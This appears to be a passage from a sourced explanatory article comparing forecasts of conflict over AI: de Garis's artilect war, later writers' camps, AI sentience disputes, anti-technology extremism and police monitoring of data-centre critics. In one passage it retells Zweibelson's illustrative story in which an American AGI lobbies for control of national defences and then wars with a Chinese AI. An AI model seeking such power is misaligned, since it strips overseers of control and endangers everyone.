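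De Garis used the same setting but changed the order of events. Moravec's machines are already in space when the peace begins, whereas de Garis's Cosmists are humans who go to space to build the machines, and the Terrans pursue them before they finish. Finney noted that the Cosmists would then have to develop weapons as quickly as possible. Separation is therefore most dangerous at the start, when the colony has given the Terrans a reason to attack but does not yet have artilects to defend it.

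De Garis called it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people would get used to artilects, which would then surpass them and leave the planet without harming anyone. He suggested that the machines might lose interest in humans after rebuilding themselves to think faster. They could use particles far smaller than atoms, packed at densities like those inside a neutron star. Signals would have a million times less distance to travel, so these artilects could think about a million times faster than ordinary ones, and people would seem to them almost as slow as rocks. He added that the change might set off a new war between the larger machines and the smaller ones.

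He again objected that Terran leaders would not risk relying on the machines to leave, or to die out or kill one another in space. He also considered whether still more advanced alien machines might step in to save humanity, which he called science fiction even by his standards, and decided that they would probably help the artilects.

Hugo de Garis looked for clues in the apparent absence of aliens. One of his explanations was that most civilisations destroy themselves while changing from biological to artificial intelligence. Another was that mature artilects, his term for superhuman AIs, ignore creatures like us. The first would support his forecast of war and the second would support peaceful separation, so the absence of aliens gives no reason to prefer either.

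Separation matters little for the next few years. The AI systems of 2026 run in data centres on Earth and depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. Their owners also want them close to paying customers. A machine would need mines, factories and power stations in space before it could operate apart from people, and any dispute over whether to build it would have started long before then.

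### Too fast for a war

The objection that made de Garis think the most came from a reader who had found one of his articles through CNN's website. The reader pointed out that the two camps would form only when intelligent machines were close or already existed. If the machines then improved exponentially, people would find out whether they were hostile before the leading thinkers on each side had finished arguing.

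De Garis accepted this argument, writing that if machines could escape human control in seconds, they would control humanity's fate and the whole debate would become "irrelevant". His five-year minimum for a war applied to the *climbing time*, his term for the period from the first signs of machine intelligence to the start of runaway growth. He thought ten years would be enough for a war to develop.

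He expected the climb to take at least ten years, and in one reply said decades. He argued that engineers would have to copy the human brain, which evolution had put together from many thousands of pieces, and that neuroscientists would have to work out how it functioned one piece at a time. During those years, machines clever enough to be dangerous but not clever enough to run away would cause what he called "partial disasters", and the public would have time to react. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he again said that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart.

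Part of this reply is now out of date. Engineers built the AI systems of 2026 without first discovering how the brain works, so slow progress in neuroscience does not limit AI development as de Garis assumed it would.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The 2027 and 2040 dates are for different achievements, since AI could replace AI researchers well before it could do every other job. But the forecasters still disagree,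 because Erdil gave only about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Whether there is time for de Garis's war depends on which forecast is right and when the climb began. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, runaway growth in 2027 would mean a climb of about five years, right at his limit. Runaway growth in 2040 would mean a climb of more than 17 years, which is plenty by his reckoning. His limit was only a guess, so a difference of a year or two matters little.

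His story also depends on technology that would not exist if superhuman AI arrived as early as 2027. He assumed that by the time of the war, space travel would be cheap enough for Cosmists to leave Earth in large numbers, for example to found a secret colony on an asteroid, and that both sides would have the weapons of the late twenty-first century.

A political movement might need years to arm itself, but governments already have armies and nuclear weapons, and one that believed a rival was weeks away from runaway AI could order an air strike the same day. Rapid progress is therefore a better argument against a civil war between Cosmists and Terrans than against a war between states.

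Even if superhuman AI arrives without a war among humans, the outcome could still be bad. De Garis distinguished an artilect war, in which humans fight one another, from a "species dominance war", in which they fight the machines. If AI improves too fast for an artilect war to happen, a species dominance war still could, and he thought humans would have no chance of winning it.

### Technology or politics

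The speed argument depends almost entirely on technology, although governments could give the camps more time by slowing AI down. Separation requires machines that can survive in space, but opponents on Earth would also have to let the machines' builders leave. Merger requires brain implants that nobody has built yet, and then a political settlement between those who use them and those who refuse. Goertzel's peaceful rise depends most on politics, because although engineers may learn how to make a superintelligence kind, frightened people would have to believe them before it existed.

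## Later forecasts of a split over AI's power and moral standing

Later writers kept de Garis's idea that people will divide over what AI should become, but few kept the same camps. The sociologist James Hughes expected the dispute to play out in elections and parliaments. Dan Faggella and the military theorist Ben Zweibelson foresee war mainly between rival powers that both want stronger AI, so neither side would hold the Terran view that godlike AI should not be built. The philosopher Jonathan Birch expects people to divide over whether AI systems have feelings, which could happen long before any machine is godlike.

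### A new line across left and right

The idea that attitudes to technology would cut across left and right is older than de Garis's forecast. In 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary published *Upwingers*, a manifesto for an "up wing" opposed to the whole "Right-Left establishment". *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* recounts that he foresaw a world with no limits left on human life and renamed himself FM-2030 after the year he hoped to turn 100.

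In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes expected biotechnology to add a third dimension to politics, alongside economics and culture. Transhumanists, at one end, want people to be free to improve their bodies and minds with technology. Bioconservatives, at the other, want to keep human nature roughly as it is. Both groups attract people from left and right, so a Christian who objects to redesigning God's work may ally with a green campaigner who distrusts biotechnology companies.

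Hughes was on the transhumanist side, but as a social democrat he wanted governments to check that the new technologies were safe and to make them available to the poor. He expected the two camps to campaign, vote and pass laws. He also argued that citizenship should depend on being a person, which he defined as being self-aware, and not on being human. By that test, a self-aware machine could claim rights even if it were no more intelligent than its owner.

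A division that cuts across older ones tends to restrain people, because an opponent on brain implants may be an ally on taxes. This restraint lasts only as long as people still care about the older issues. Faggella predicts a moment, which he calls the "political singularity", when they will care much less about them. London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) describes it as the point when the public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so under what conditions. De Garis similarly expected species dominance, a phrase that Faggella also uses, to overshadow other political issues.

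Faggella describes more camps than de Garis did. His table has nine positions, which sort people by the future they want as machines become more powerful and by the methods they would use to bring it about. De Garis sorted people only by the future they wanted. Two people who both hope that AI will outgrow humanity can disagree completely about method if one wants an international body to build it and the other wants companies to race. The first might work for years with someone who wants humans to stay in charge, since both want to stop the race. A war between two sides is harder to imagine with nine positions, although people with subtle opinions do sometimes join one of two sides once fighting starts. The table also doesn't show how many people hold each position, and some positions may have hardly any supporters.

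### A war between builders

Since 2013, Faggella has appealed for humanity to decide together what it wants to turn into. In *The International Governance of AI*, an undated essay for Emerj, the market research company he founded, he expects super-powerful AI and brain enhancement to become possible between about 2040 and 2060. He thinks people and nations always act in their own interest, so there will be an arms race unless somebody prevents it. He argues that the winner might rule a "potentially final human empire", and that no government could accept a rival in that position. Citing de Garis's gigadeath, he warns that a war fought with such technology could end in human extinction.

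Faggella saw Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI as the start of this race. In Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, named after the United Nations' development goals, he lists "nations, political parties, and religious groups" as the likely sides in a global conflict over which future to aim for. For example, some countries might ban brain enhancement while others upgrade as many of their citizens as they can.

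He also predicts that countries with strong technology industries will resist international control and press for faster development, while those with weaker ones will ask for oversight and a slower pace so that they are not left behind. A government could therefore change sides if it acquired a good laboratory. De Garis's camps are divided by convictions about humanity's place in the universe, which people do not give up as easily.

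To prevent the war, Faggella wants an international body that would agree on which futures to pursue and monitor research in every country, a hope he calls unreasonably optimistic. He concedes that nations may be unable to unite without first fighting a war, which they might not survive. Under his timeline, they had two decades or more to try, but they would have almost no time if AI matches the best researchers in 2027, as some forecasters now expect.

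The argument is weakest in moving from selfishness to war. Selfish governments also want to survive, which is one reason the nuclear powers have avoided fighting one another directly for so long. Faggella also uses "conflict" to mean anything from diplomatic bargaining to extinction. He writes that conflict is unavoidable, which is almost certainly true of bargaining, and he hopes that diplomacy will keep it from escalating.

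In 2023 most military discussion of AI concerned weapons and targeting. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Ben Zweibelson (2023), who writes for American officers, asked what would happen if an AI could also form strategy, conduct diplomacy and run a whole defence department better than any human. He borrowed the word *singleton* from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single authority at the top of human organisation that can solve every major problem of global coordination. A government or an enhanced human could also be a singleton. No empire has become one, because none has lasted forever or covered the whole world.

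Zweibelson thought an AI singleton might either end war altogether, since there would be nobody left to fight, or lead to a catastrophic war between those who had a working singleton and those still trying to build one. Such a war would resemble de Garis's "first strike", in which one side must act before the other becomes unbeatable. But here both sides are builders, and both are willing to hand human decisions to their own machine.

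Zweibelson thought in 2023 that superhuman AI was "decades if not centuries away". He reminded sceptics of a 1903 prediction in the *New York Times*, published a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew, that the aeroplane could be as much as ten million years away. By February 2026 he expected superhuman AI within ten years. This brought the conflict he forecast forward by decades, whereas de Garis moved his predicted war further into the future as he rewrote his forecast.

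Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a story about how a war might start. In late 2026, OpenAI announces that it has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that far exceeds human ability. Under pressure from frightened voters, Western governments forbid any such system to harm humans. Some companies sue to prevent a government takeover but lose in the Supreme Court. In 2027, China announces its own AGI, partly stolen from American laboratories, and the US government seizes OpenAI's. Over the next few years, both countries grow extremely rich and prepare for war.

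The American machine then begs for control of the country's defences, arguing that only it can stop a Chinese attack. It gets control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese machine judges the threat almost certain and responds. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology in a fight that no human can see. People are left with seventeenth-century tools, and neither government knows who won.

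De Garis named two kinds of war, one among humans over artilects and one between humans and artilects. Zweibelson describes a war between machines, with humans as bystanders. The rule against harming people would protect very few of them. If more than eight billion people suddenly had to live by seventeenth-century methods, which fed well under a billion, most would starve. The death toll would reach the scale de Garis called gigadeath without any fighting between Cosmists and Terrans.

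The story depends on several things going wrong in order, and its exact date is there to make it vivid. The least likely step may be the last one humans take, when American leaders give one machine control of everything even though they know a rival machine is watching. In the story, voters' fear leads the government to seize the laboratories, which puts the most powerful AI in the hands of a state that has an enemy. A movement to restrain AI companies could therefore help cause the arms race that Faggella fears.

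### Tribes and elites

The same article describes three "AI tribes" that argue about the war but are not the sides fighting it. *Boomers* think AI will remain a useful tool under human control, perhaps because developers will run out of training data. (In other writing about AI, a boomer is often an enthusiast.) *Doomers* expect a catastrophe. *Groomers* think AGI is unstoppable but will bring a paradise if people prepare carefully enough. Zweibelson places the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic near the groomers and says Elon Musk moves between the groomers and the doomers.

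None of the tribes matches de Garis's Cosmists, because the groomers want a paradise for humans, not a successor to them. The doomers don't quite match his Terrans either. Zweibelson includes among them both people who want nobody to build AGI and people who fear that an authoritarian state will build it first, a fear that gives them a reason to hurry. The two groups would vote against each other on a ban.

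The boomers matter most for how soon a conflict might start, because people who think superhuman AI is impossible have no reason to join either side. Zweibelson thinks their numbers have fallen but that they remain powerful. In early 2026 he wrote that AI could not yet independently produce a doctoral thesis comparable to a human's, and that AGI would be close once it could. His figure for the doomers, that one in three experts in a 2012–13 poll expected AI to harm or eliminate humanity, is unreliable. The pollsters, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reported that the experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, which does not mean that a third of them expected one.

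Joe Allen, who has covered transhumanism for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, describes the split as one between a small elite and everyone else. His *Countdown to Gigadeath*, written as joebot, retells de Garis's forecast from the viewpoint of the people who would have to live with the results. In his account, a few "tech geeks" who believe that the universe has no god have decided to build one, and everyone else can kneel to it or be pushed aside. Allen compares this machine to the Demiurge, the blundering lesser god who made the material world in Gnostic belief.

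De Garis also expected Cosmism to be a religion, and Allen calls de Garis's vision the "most honest" of those that transhumanists offer. Allen adds a grievance about power. He accuses technology companies of warping public opinion, and he complains that the police used facial recognition to find participants in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. These complaints don't depend on AI becoming superhuman, so a movement built on them could recruit people who have no opinion about artilects and might grow larger than a purely Terran one.

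In Allen's forecast, ordinary people would also face more powerful opponents than the Terrans do in de Garis's 2001 story, where the Terrans eventually win over nearly every government. Those opponents are armed forces in the United States, Britain and China that already want to combine soldiers with machines. Allen warns readers who rely on a rifle that a drone will find them first, so a Terran victory seems unlikely.

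Allen is less sure about the war than his title suggests. He calls himself agnostic about superhuman AI and gives no date for the conflict. He thinks an ordinary nuclear war with Russia or China is about as likely, and that it would prevent the war de Garis predicts.

He also makes the forecast easier to fulfil by describing artilects as "basically AGI". De Garis meant something far more powerful than the AGI that several companies are now trying to build. A machine about as clever as its makers would not inspire the same worship or terror, so some of de Garis's reasons for expecting war do not apply to AGI.

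Allen suspects that de Garis's main influence has been on China, where he worked from 2006 to 2010, but admits that nobody knows how much technology de Garis and his colleague Ben Goertzel passed on. Huang Tiejun, the dean of a leading AI institute in Beijing, expressed a Cosmist view when he told a conference that superintelligence would come sooner or later, "so why wait?" Allen concludes from this and similar statements that a "transhuman impulse runs through the Chinese soul", but remarks by a handful of officials and researchers do not show what more than a billion people believe.

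### Whether an AI can suffer

The wars that Faggella and Zweibelson describe could take place between machines that feel nothing, but other researchers expect conflict over whether AI systems have feelings. In November 2024 Birch, who teaches at the London School of Economics and is known for his work on animal sentience, warned in the *Guardian* of "social ruptures" between people who think AI systems are conscious and people who are sure they are not. One side would accuse the other of cruelly exploiting beings that can suffer, and the other would reply that its accusers had been fooled by an imitation. Birch described subcultures that despise each other but did not predict a war.

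Such a dispute could last a very long time, because nobody has a test that would settle it. An animal nursing a wound gives some evidence of pain. But a chatbot has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so it can produce the same words whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Developers can also train a system to claim or deny feelings. By contrast, people would find out the answer to de Garis's question, whether artilects would spare humanity, once artilects existed.

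Surveys suggest that the disagreement would divide people within most groups in society. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 838 Americans. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. The public was more inclined than the researchers to think such AI would never exist (25 per cent against 10 per cent).

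The two groups gave similar answers, so any split would probably not be between experts and everyone else. Within each group, people disagreed about whether anyone should create such systems and what rights they should have. More people supported protecting the systems' welfare than opposed it, though support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. All of these questions asked people to imagine an AI that had experiences. In practice, people would be arguing about whether an AI has experiences at all, and someone who favours rights for conscious machines may never accept that a particular machine is conscious.

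Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) put similar questions to 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance that a computer capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. These figures may be too high, because people who choose to study digital minds probably take them more seriously than most. Even if the chances are much lower, the dispute could begin before the war de Garis forecast for late this century.

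This dispute could lead people to defend AI even if they don't want it to become superhuman. For example, a man attached to a chatbot that imitates his late wife might fight a company's plan to switch it off without wanting it to become more intelligent. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored it for paying customers. Most of them may simply have missed a product they liked, but they wanted the older model back even though a more capable one had replaced it.

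Some defenders would rather that nobody built such machines. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because he feared that it could produce suffering on an enormous scale. People can care about the welfare of AI systems without wanting more of them built or wanting them to hold power. Someone with Metzinger's worry might campaign with the Terrans against building new systems, and then oppose the same group over whether to delete existing ones.

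Supporters of superhuman AI could also split over whether it can feel. A company that hopes to sell the labour of millions of AI workers has good reason to insist that they feel nothing, since workers with rights might refuse the job. A successionist who values AI because it may be conscious would be appalled by that attitude. Someone's view on whether machines can suffer is therefore a poor guide to whether they want machines to surpass humanity.

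The animal rights movement is the nearest precedent for how violent this conflict might become. Most campaigners have protested lawfully, but a small minority have raided laboratories. People who believed that a data centre held millions of suffering minds might feel justified in doing much more. But they would have an unusual reason to hold back, because burning down the building would destroy the minds they wanted to save.

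### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Camps | Trigger | Expected violence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, 2004 | Transhumanists and bioconservatives | Technology that enhances humans | Little; the camps use democratic politics | This century |
| Faggella, for Emerj | Rival nations, parties and religious groups | A race to control what comes after humans | War and possibly extinction, unless nations cooperate | Powerful AI in about 2040–2060 |
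| Allen, as joebot | A technological elite and ordinary people | Attempts to build a digital god | Possibly billions of deaths, but he is unsure | None |
| Zweibelson, 2023 | Owners of an AI singleton and those still building one | An AI that takes over central decisions | Either lasting peace or a catastrophic war | Decades away or more |
| Zweibelson, 2026 | Boomers, doomers and groomers; in the war, American and Chinese AGI | An AGI takes control of US defences | Collapse of civilisation | 2030, in an illustrative story |
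| Birch, 2024 | People who think AI is conscious and people who do not | AI that appears to have feelings | Social ruptures, with no war predicted | None |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | None named | Computers capable of subjective experience | None predicted | Even odds of such computers by 2050 |

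## Forecasts that the conflict will be about jobs, land and power

Several scholars of political violence expect conflict over AI to start with things people already fight about, such as lost jobs, electricity bills, police surveillance and who decides what gets built near their homes. On this view, someone could burn down a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI, without having any opinion about superhuman AI. Superhuman AI would not have to exist for the conflict to start, so it could begin decades before de Garis's war.

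### How AI creates grievances

In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), a report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada asked whether AI could give people reasons for violence even if the attackers never used it. Most researchers who study AI and terrorism ask instead how terrorists might use AI, for example to make propaganda or plan attacks.

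He sorts the reasons into three groups. The economic reasons include losing work to a machine, watching a few companies grow rich, and living beside a data centre that takes local water and power. Displaced workers also lose status, because their skills now seem never to have been worth much. The political reasons arise when governments fail to regulate AI, or use it to choose military targets, track immigrants or decide who gets benefits. The personal reasons range from loneliness to the suicide of a child after long conversations with a chatbot.

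These harms often have no obvious culprit, a problem Veilleux-Lepage calls the *accountability gap*. Suppose a program rejects a woman's claim for benefits. Its designers made the relevant choices months earlier without knowing about her, and the official who sends the letter did not make the decision. He thinks her anger may shift to someone or something she can see, such as the head of an AI company, a politician or a building.

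The speed of change makes this worse. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while retraining schemes, courts and regulators take years to adjust. In the meantime, people may conclude that lawful complaints will achieve nothing. He considers that belief the most consistent precondition for moving from grievance to violence.

Hundreds of millions of people have grievances like these, but he counted fewer than a handful of alleged attackers. He therefore claims only that the grievances are necessary for this kind of violence, not sufficient, and he does not predict whether or when it will become common. His examples come mostly from North America and western Europe, and he expects China, India and the Gulf states to differ.

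People can act on a grievance even when the harm behind it is not real. In 2020, people who believed that 5G phone networks spread Covid-19 destroyed about 90 masts in Britain. Veilleux-Lepage expects attacks on AI infrastructure to follow a similar pattern, except that some of the harms people blame on AI have happened. Governments can try to repair those harms, but they could not have stopped the attacks on the masts that way, because 5G did not spread Covid-19.

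### From executives to councillors

Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to switch to easier targets as others become better protected. If chief executives hire bodyguards, the risk moves to researchers on open university campuses, and if a company fortifies its offices, the risk moves to the electrical substation that serves them. Local politicians who approve data centres are even easier targets, because their addresses are often public, few have any security, and their neighbours know how they voted.

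Animal rights extremists in Britain similarly pressured laboratories' suppliers as well as the laboratories themselves. The equivalent suppliers for AI would be construction firms, power utilities and cooling contractors.

The evidence that this is happening with AI is thin. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had publicly supported a data centre. Four days later, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The councillor was attacked first, so his case is not evidence that attackers turned to him after Altman tightened his security. Anyone angry about the data centre also knew to blame him, which is a simpler explanation than the accountability gap. Local officials may well face more threats, most likely because they make unpopular decisions.

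The suspect in the Altman case had written that the AI race would probably lead to human extinction, which is a Terran's reason for opposing AI rather than a complaint about wages or water. Veilleux-Lepage discusses such people separately because the harm they fear has not happened yet, and he expects them to choose targets whose loss would delay AI, such as suppliers or key staff. He also worries about AI researchers who come to believe they helped build something catastrophic. Whistleblowers leak documents hoping that someone will act on them, but a researcher who thought it was too late for that might turn to sabotage. He found no documented case of this.

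### The strands of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, studies people who want to get rid of all modern technology. His book *Stop the Machines* traces the idea from the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machinery from 1811, to present-day anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. *A Silent Escalation* (2026) explains that these extremists see technology as a single "mega-machine" that sustains itself and reduces people to cogs. They think it threatens people's livelihoods, identity and survival. AI has become a major focus for them partly because it raises all three fears.

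They want much more than de Garis's Terrans do, and even a worldwide ban on superhuman AI would not satisfy them.

Insurrectionary anarchists believe that technology is turning society into a prison run by the state and a technical elite. They work in small cells and mostly attack property. One German network, the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), burned power cables in Berlin in January 2026 and gave AI's demand for electricity as one of its reasons.

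Eco-extremists want to defend wild nature against civilisation. The most violent belong to Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network that emerged in Mexico in 2011. Lubrano blames the network for killing a nanotechnology scientist that year. It later declared that any citizen was a fair target, but it seems to have become less active since.

Eco-fascists combine environmentalism with racism. They claim the land for peoples they consider superior, and many want to speed up the collapse of modern society so that their own race can return to a life close to nature.

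All three strands borrow from Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. His manifesto argued that people are biologically unable to adapt to industrial society, and that even those who seem to run the system no longer control it. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history of the movement, argues that he was not an ecological radical because he wanted to destroy the system mainly for the sake of human beings rather than nature.

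All of these strands admire Kaczynski, but his views fit awkwardly with theirs. He called himself an anarchist but told opponents of technology to be "resolutely anti-leftist". He disowned the Mexican network in 2012 and rejected the eco-fascists' white supremacism, though eco-fascists still call him a saint. Their shared admiration for him has not brought the strands under one leadership.

### One target, many reasons

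A data centre can offend people who agree on almost nothing else.

| Opponent | Objection to a data centre | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby resident | It uses water, makes noise and raises electricity bills | Cancelling or moving the project, or lower bills |
| Displaced worker | The AI it runs took their job | New work or a secure income |
| Insurrectionary anarchist | It serves surveillance and war | An end to the state and its technology |
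| Eco-extremist | It belongs to a civilisation that destroys nature | An end to civilisation |
| Eco-fascist | It supports a society they want to see collapse | Collapse, then life on the land for one race |
| Person who fears extinction | It may train a machine that kills everyone | An enforced halt to superhuman AI |

In *War Against Technology* (2026), Lubrano reviewed recent attacks in Europe and North America and found that the attackers were increasingly choosing similar targets, with only limited coordination. An earlier analysis for the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, warned that hatred of technology could create "dangerous synergies" between movements that otherwise oppose each other. There has been some contact between such movements. According to HSToday, a leader of the Mexican network admitted learning how to organise from neo-Nazi groups.

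Borrowing methods is much easier than forming an alliance. Anarchists and eco-fascists would struggle to agree on what to do after a victory, because anarchists want to abolish the state and eco-fascists want a racial one. Neither group has much to offer the residents. The Vulkangruppe's attack left 45,000 homes without power, which is unlikely to help recruit people who are worried about their electricity supply.

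Existing movements might absorb much of the anger instead. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) judged AI very likely to stoke existing extremist ideologies. Lubrano told The National (2025) that anti-technology groups might win over parts of the far left and far right. But HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* points out that many people who lose their jobs to AI will blame the government, immigrants or political opponents, and will go on using AI every day. AI would then worsen political conflicts that are about other things.

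Lubrano expects low-level sabotage to continue, with occasional attacks on prominent people that may inspire imitators. He thinks the violence is escalating, but acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and that existing databases list many of them under other headings. Without a proper count, it is hard to tell whether attacks are increasing or just getting more attention.

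### Threats on the internet

In November 2025, the Soufan Center, a security research organisation in New York, reported in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* that threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the past year. It based this on a survey of online comments about new data centres. One of the most common themes was a call to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods. Many of the threats were hostile to big companies in general, and often named chief executives and mentioned their wealth.

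The centre was combining manual analysis with automated collection of anti-AI posts by May 2026, when it published *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate*. Sabotage was still the most common threat, but direct threats against people had increased, and some of the most menacing language concerned local decisions about construction. The centre also found some support for Altman's attacker, though much less than appeared online after the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024.

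The centre described the number of violent comments as "small but growing". It did not report how many posts it examined or what share were violent, and it had searched specifically for anti-AI content. Its findings therefore show that people make such threats, but not how common the threats are. The number may have grown only because people were writing more about AI.

Its observations about whom people blame are more useful. In the Spanish region of Aragon, where Amazon and Microsoft have been developing data centres, residents seemed angrier with their elected officials than with the foreign companies. In the United States, the centre expected local elections to become a major means of non-violent opposition, though it warned that candidates who support data centres might face violence.

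### What US police and security agencies expect

American security agencies have made similar forecasts in unpublished documents. In May 2026, the magazine *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The boldest prediction, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*, came from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. It wrote that chaos caused by AI "may fuel large-scale protests" within five years, and that these could turn into unrest and extremist violence, especially in large cities. This prediction would be hard to disprove, because "may" also allows for five peaceful years.

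Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* quotes a different warning from a fusion centre in western Pennsylvania, that foreign states, criminal groups and extremists might all target data centres. The agencies also watched people with very little in common. The New York bureau highlighted the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme opinions about AI and links to several murders, while several fusion centres monitored town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres.

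The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) describes a separate bulletin from December 2025, in which analysts at a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department concluded that extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The analysts had found people online discussing arson and explosives, and also cited a Facebook meme and an anarchist blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. They admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack any data centre in the area. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could...* (2026) adds that they had "medium confidence" in the threat.

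The analysts then listed signs that the danger was increasing. These included small acts of vandalism, but also calls for boycotts, "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" and "more disruptive First Amendment activity". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful protest.

Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected that the police were portraying legitimate local concerns as a breeding ground for something sinister. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told *WIRED* that agencies have long treated protest, or even strong opinions, as a precursor to violence. Past bulletins support their criticism. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that fusion centres had regularly portrayed campaigners for racial and environmental justice as threats.

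The signs also do little to help police find attackers. Hardly anyone who complains about an electricity bill goes on to attack a data centre, so watching for such complaints would produce many false alarms.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for the Philadelphia police, declined to discuss the bulletin. He said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and are not meant to portray lawful activity as criminal, and that the fusion centre respects the right to protest. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes. The Department of Homeland Security and the New York bureau did not immediately reply. Gripp did not address Hetznecker's further worry that people may keep quiet if they know the police are reading their posts.

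Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano take the threat seriously, but they warn that treating ordinary critics as extremists would convince more people that lawful opposition is useless. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes violent extremists from groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI, and from Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system but by legal and non-violent means.

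The dispute grew in September 2026, when President Trump blamed opposition to AI on a conspiracy involving China, as the journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (2026). Two days later, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no specific protests, but Klippenstein inferred that it was aimed at opponents of AI.

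### How this differs from a war between Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis expected opponents of AI to unite over whether superhuman AI should be built at all, whereas scholars who expect conflict over jobs, land and power predict many separate disputes. The forecasts should differ in whether opponents keep fighting after a local victory. De Garis's Terrans, who oppose building superhuman AI, would pursue the Cosmists, who want to build it, even to an asteroid. If the dispute is about land, however, residents of Indianapolis who block a data centre have little reason to keep opposing it once it moves to Ohio.

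The violence would also be one-sided. De Garis's Cosmists raise forces and strike back, but nobody in Veilleux-Lepage's or Lubrano's account takes up arms for AI. Companies hire guards and call the police instead. Attackers could still kill many people, for instance by cutting off a city's electricity in winter, but they would be very unlikely to kill billions.

Governments could also meet many of the demands. Veilleux-Lepage recommends human oversight of important automated decisions, legally enforceable audits, clear lines of responsibility and accessible ways to seek redress. He cites research showing that governments that negotiated early with the anti-nuclear movement avoided the worst escalation. In France, police killed a protester and wounded more than 100 others at a 1977 demonstration against a reactor, and parts of the movement turned to sabotage.

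He also suggests that violence against machinery in nineteenth-century Britain declined once the state introduced regulation and welfare, though he notes that historians disagree about this. Britain had also sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, so concessions cannot fully explain the decline.

Some demands would be much harder to meet. No government will abolish industrial society for an eco-extremist, and a government that believes it is racing a rival to build superhuman AI may refuse to stop for people who fear extinction. If AI replaced large numbers of workers within a few years, governments might not have time for even the ordinary remedies. Some of those workers might then decide that nobody should build more capable machines and join the Terrans. But their complaint would still be about work and money, and a secure income might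 persuade many of them to leave.

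## How many people want superhuman AI and how many oppose it

De Garis based his prediction of two large camps partly on votes he took at the end of his lectures. He asked his listeners to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build artilects, "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines would decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but between 40 and 60 per cent usually did.

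Recent polls of the American public are closer to his first guess than to his votes. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and few want it to develop faster. But most polls are about AI in general, and people who give the same answer often want quite different things.

### Problems with the lecture votes

Pollsters choose people at random so that interest in a subject does not affect who answers, but de Garis's audiences had chosen to hear a builder of artificial brains talk about godlike machines. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows how badly self-selection can distort a result with the example of a poll open to anyone who signed up, in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did.

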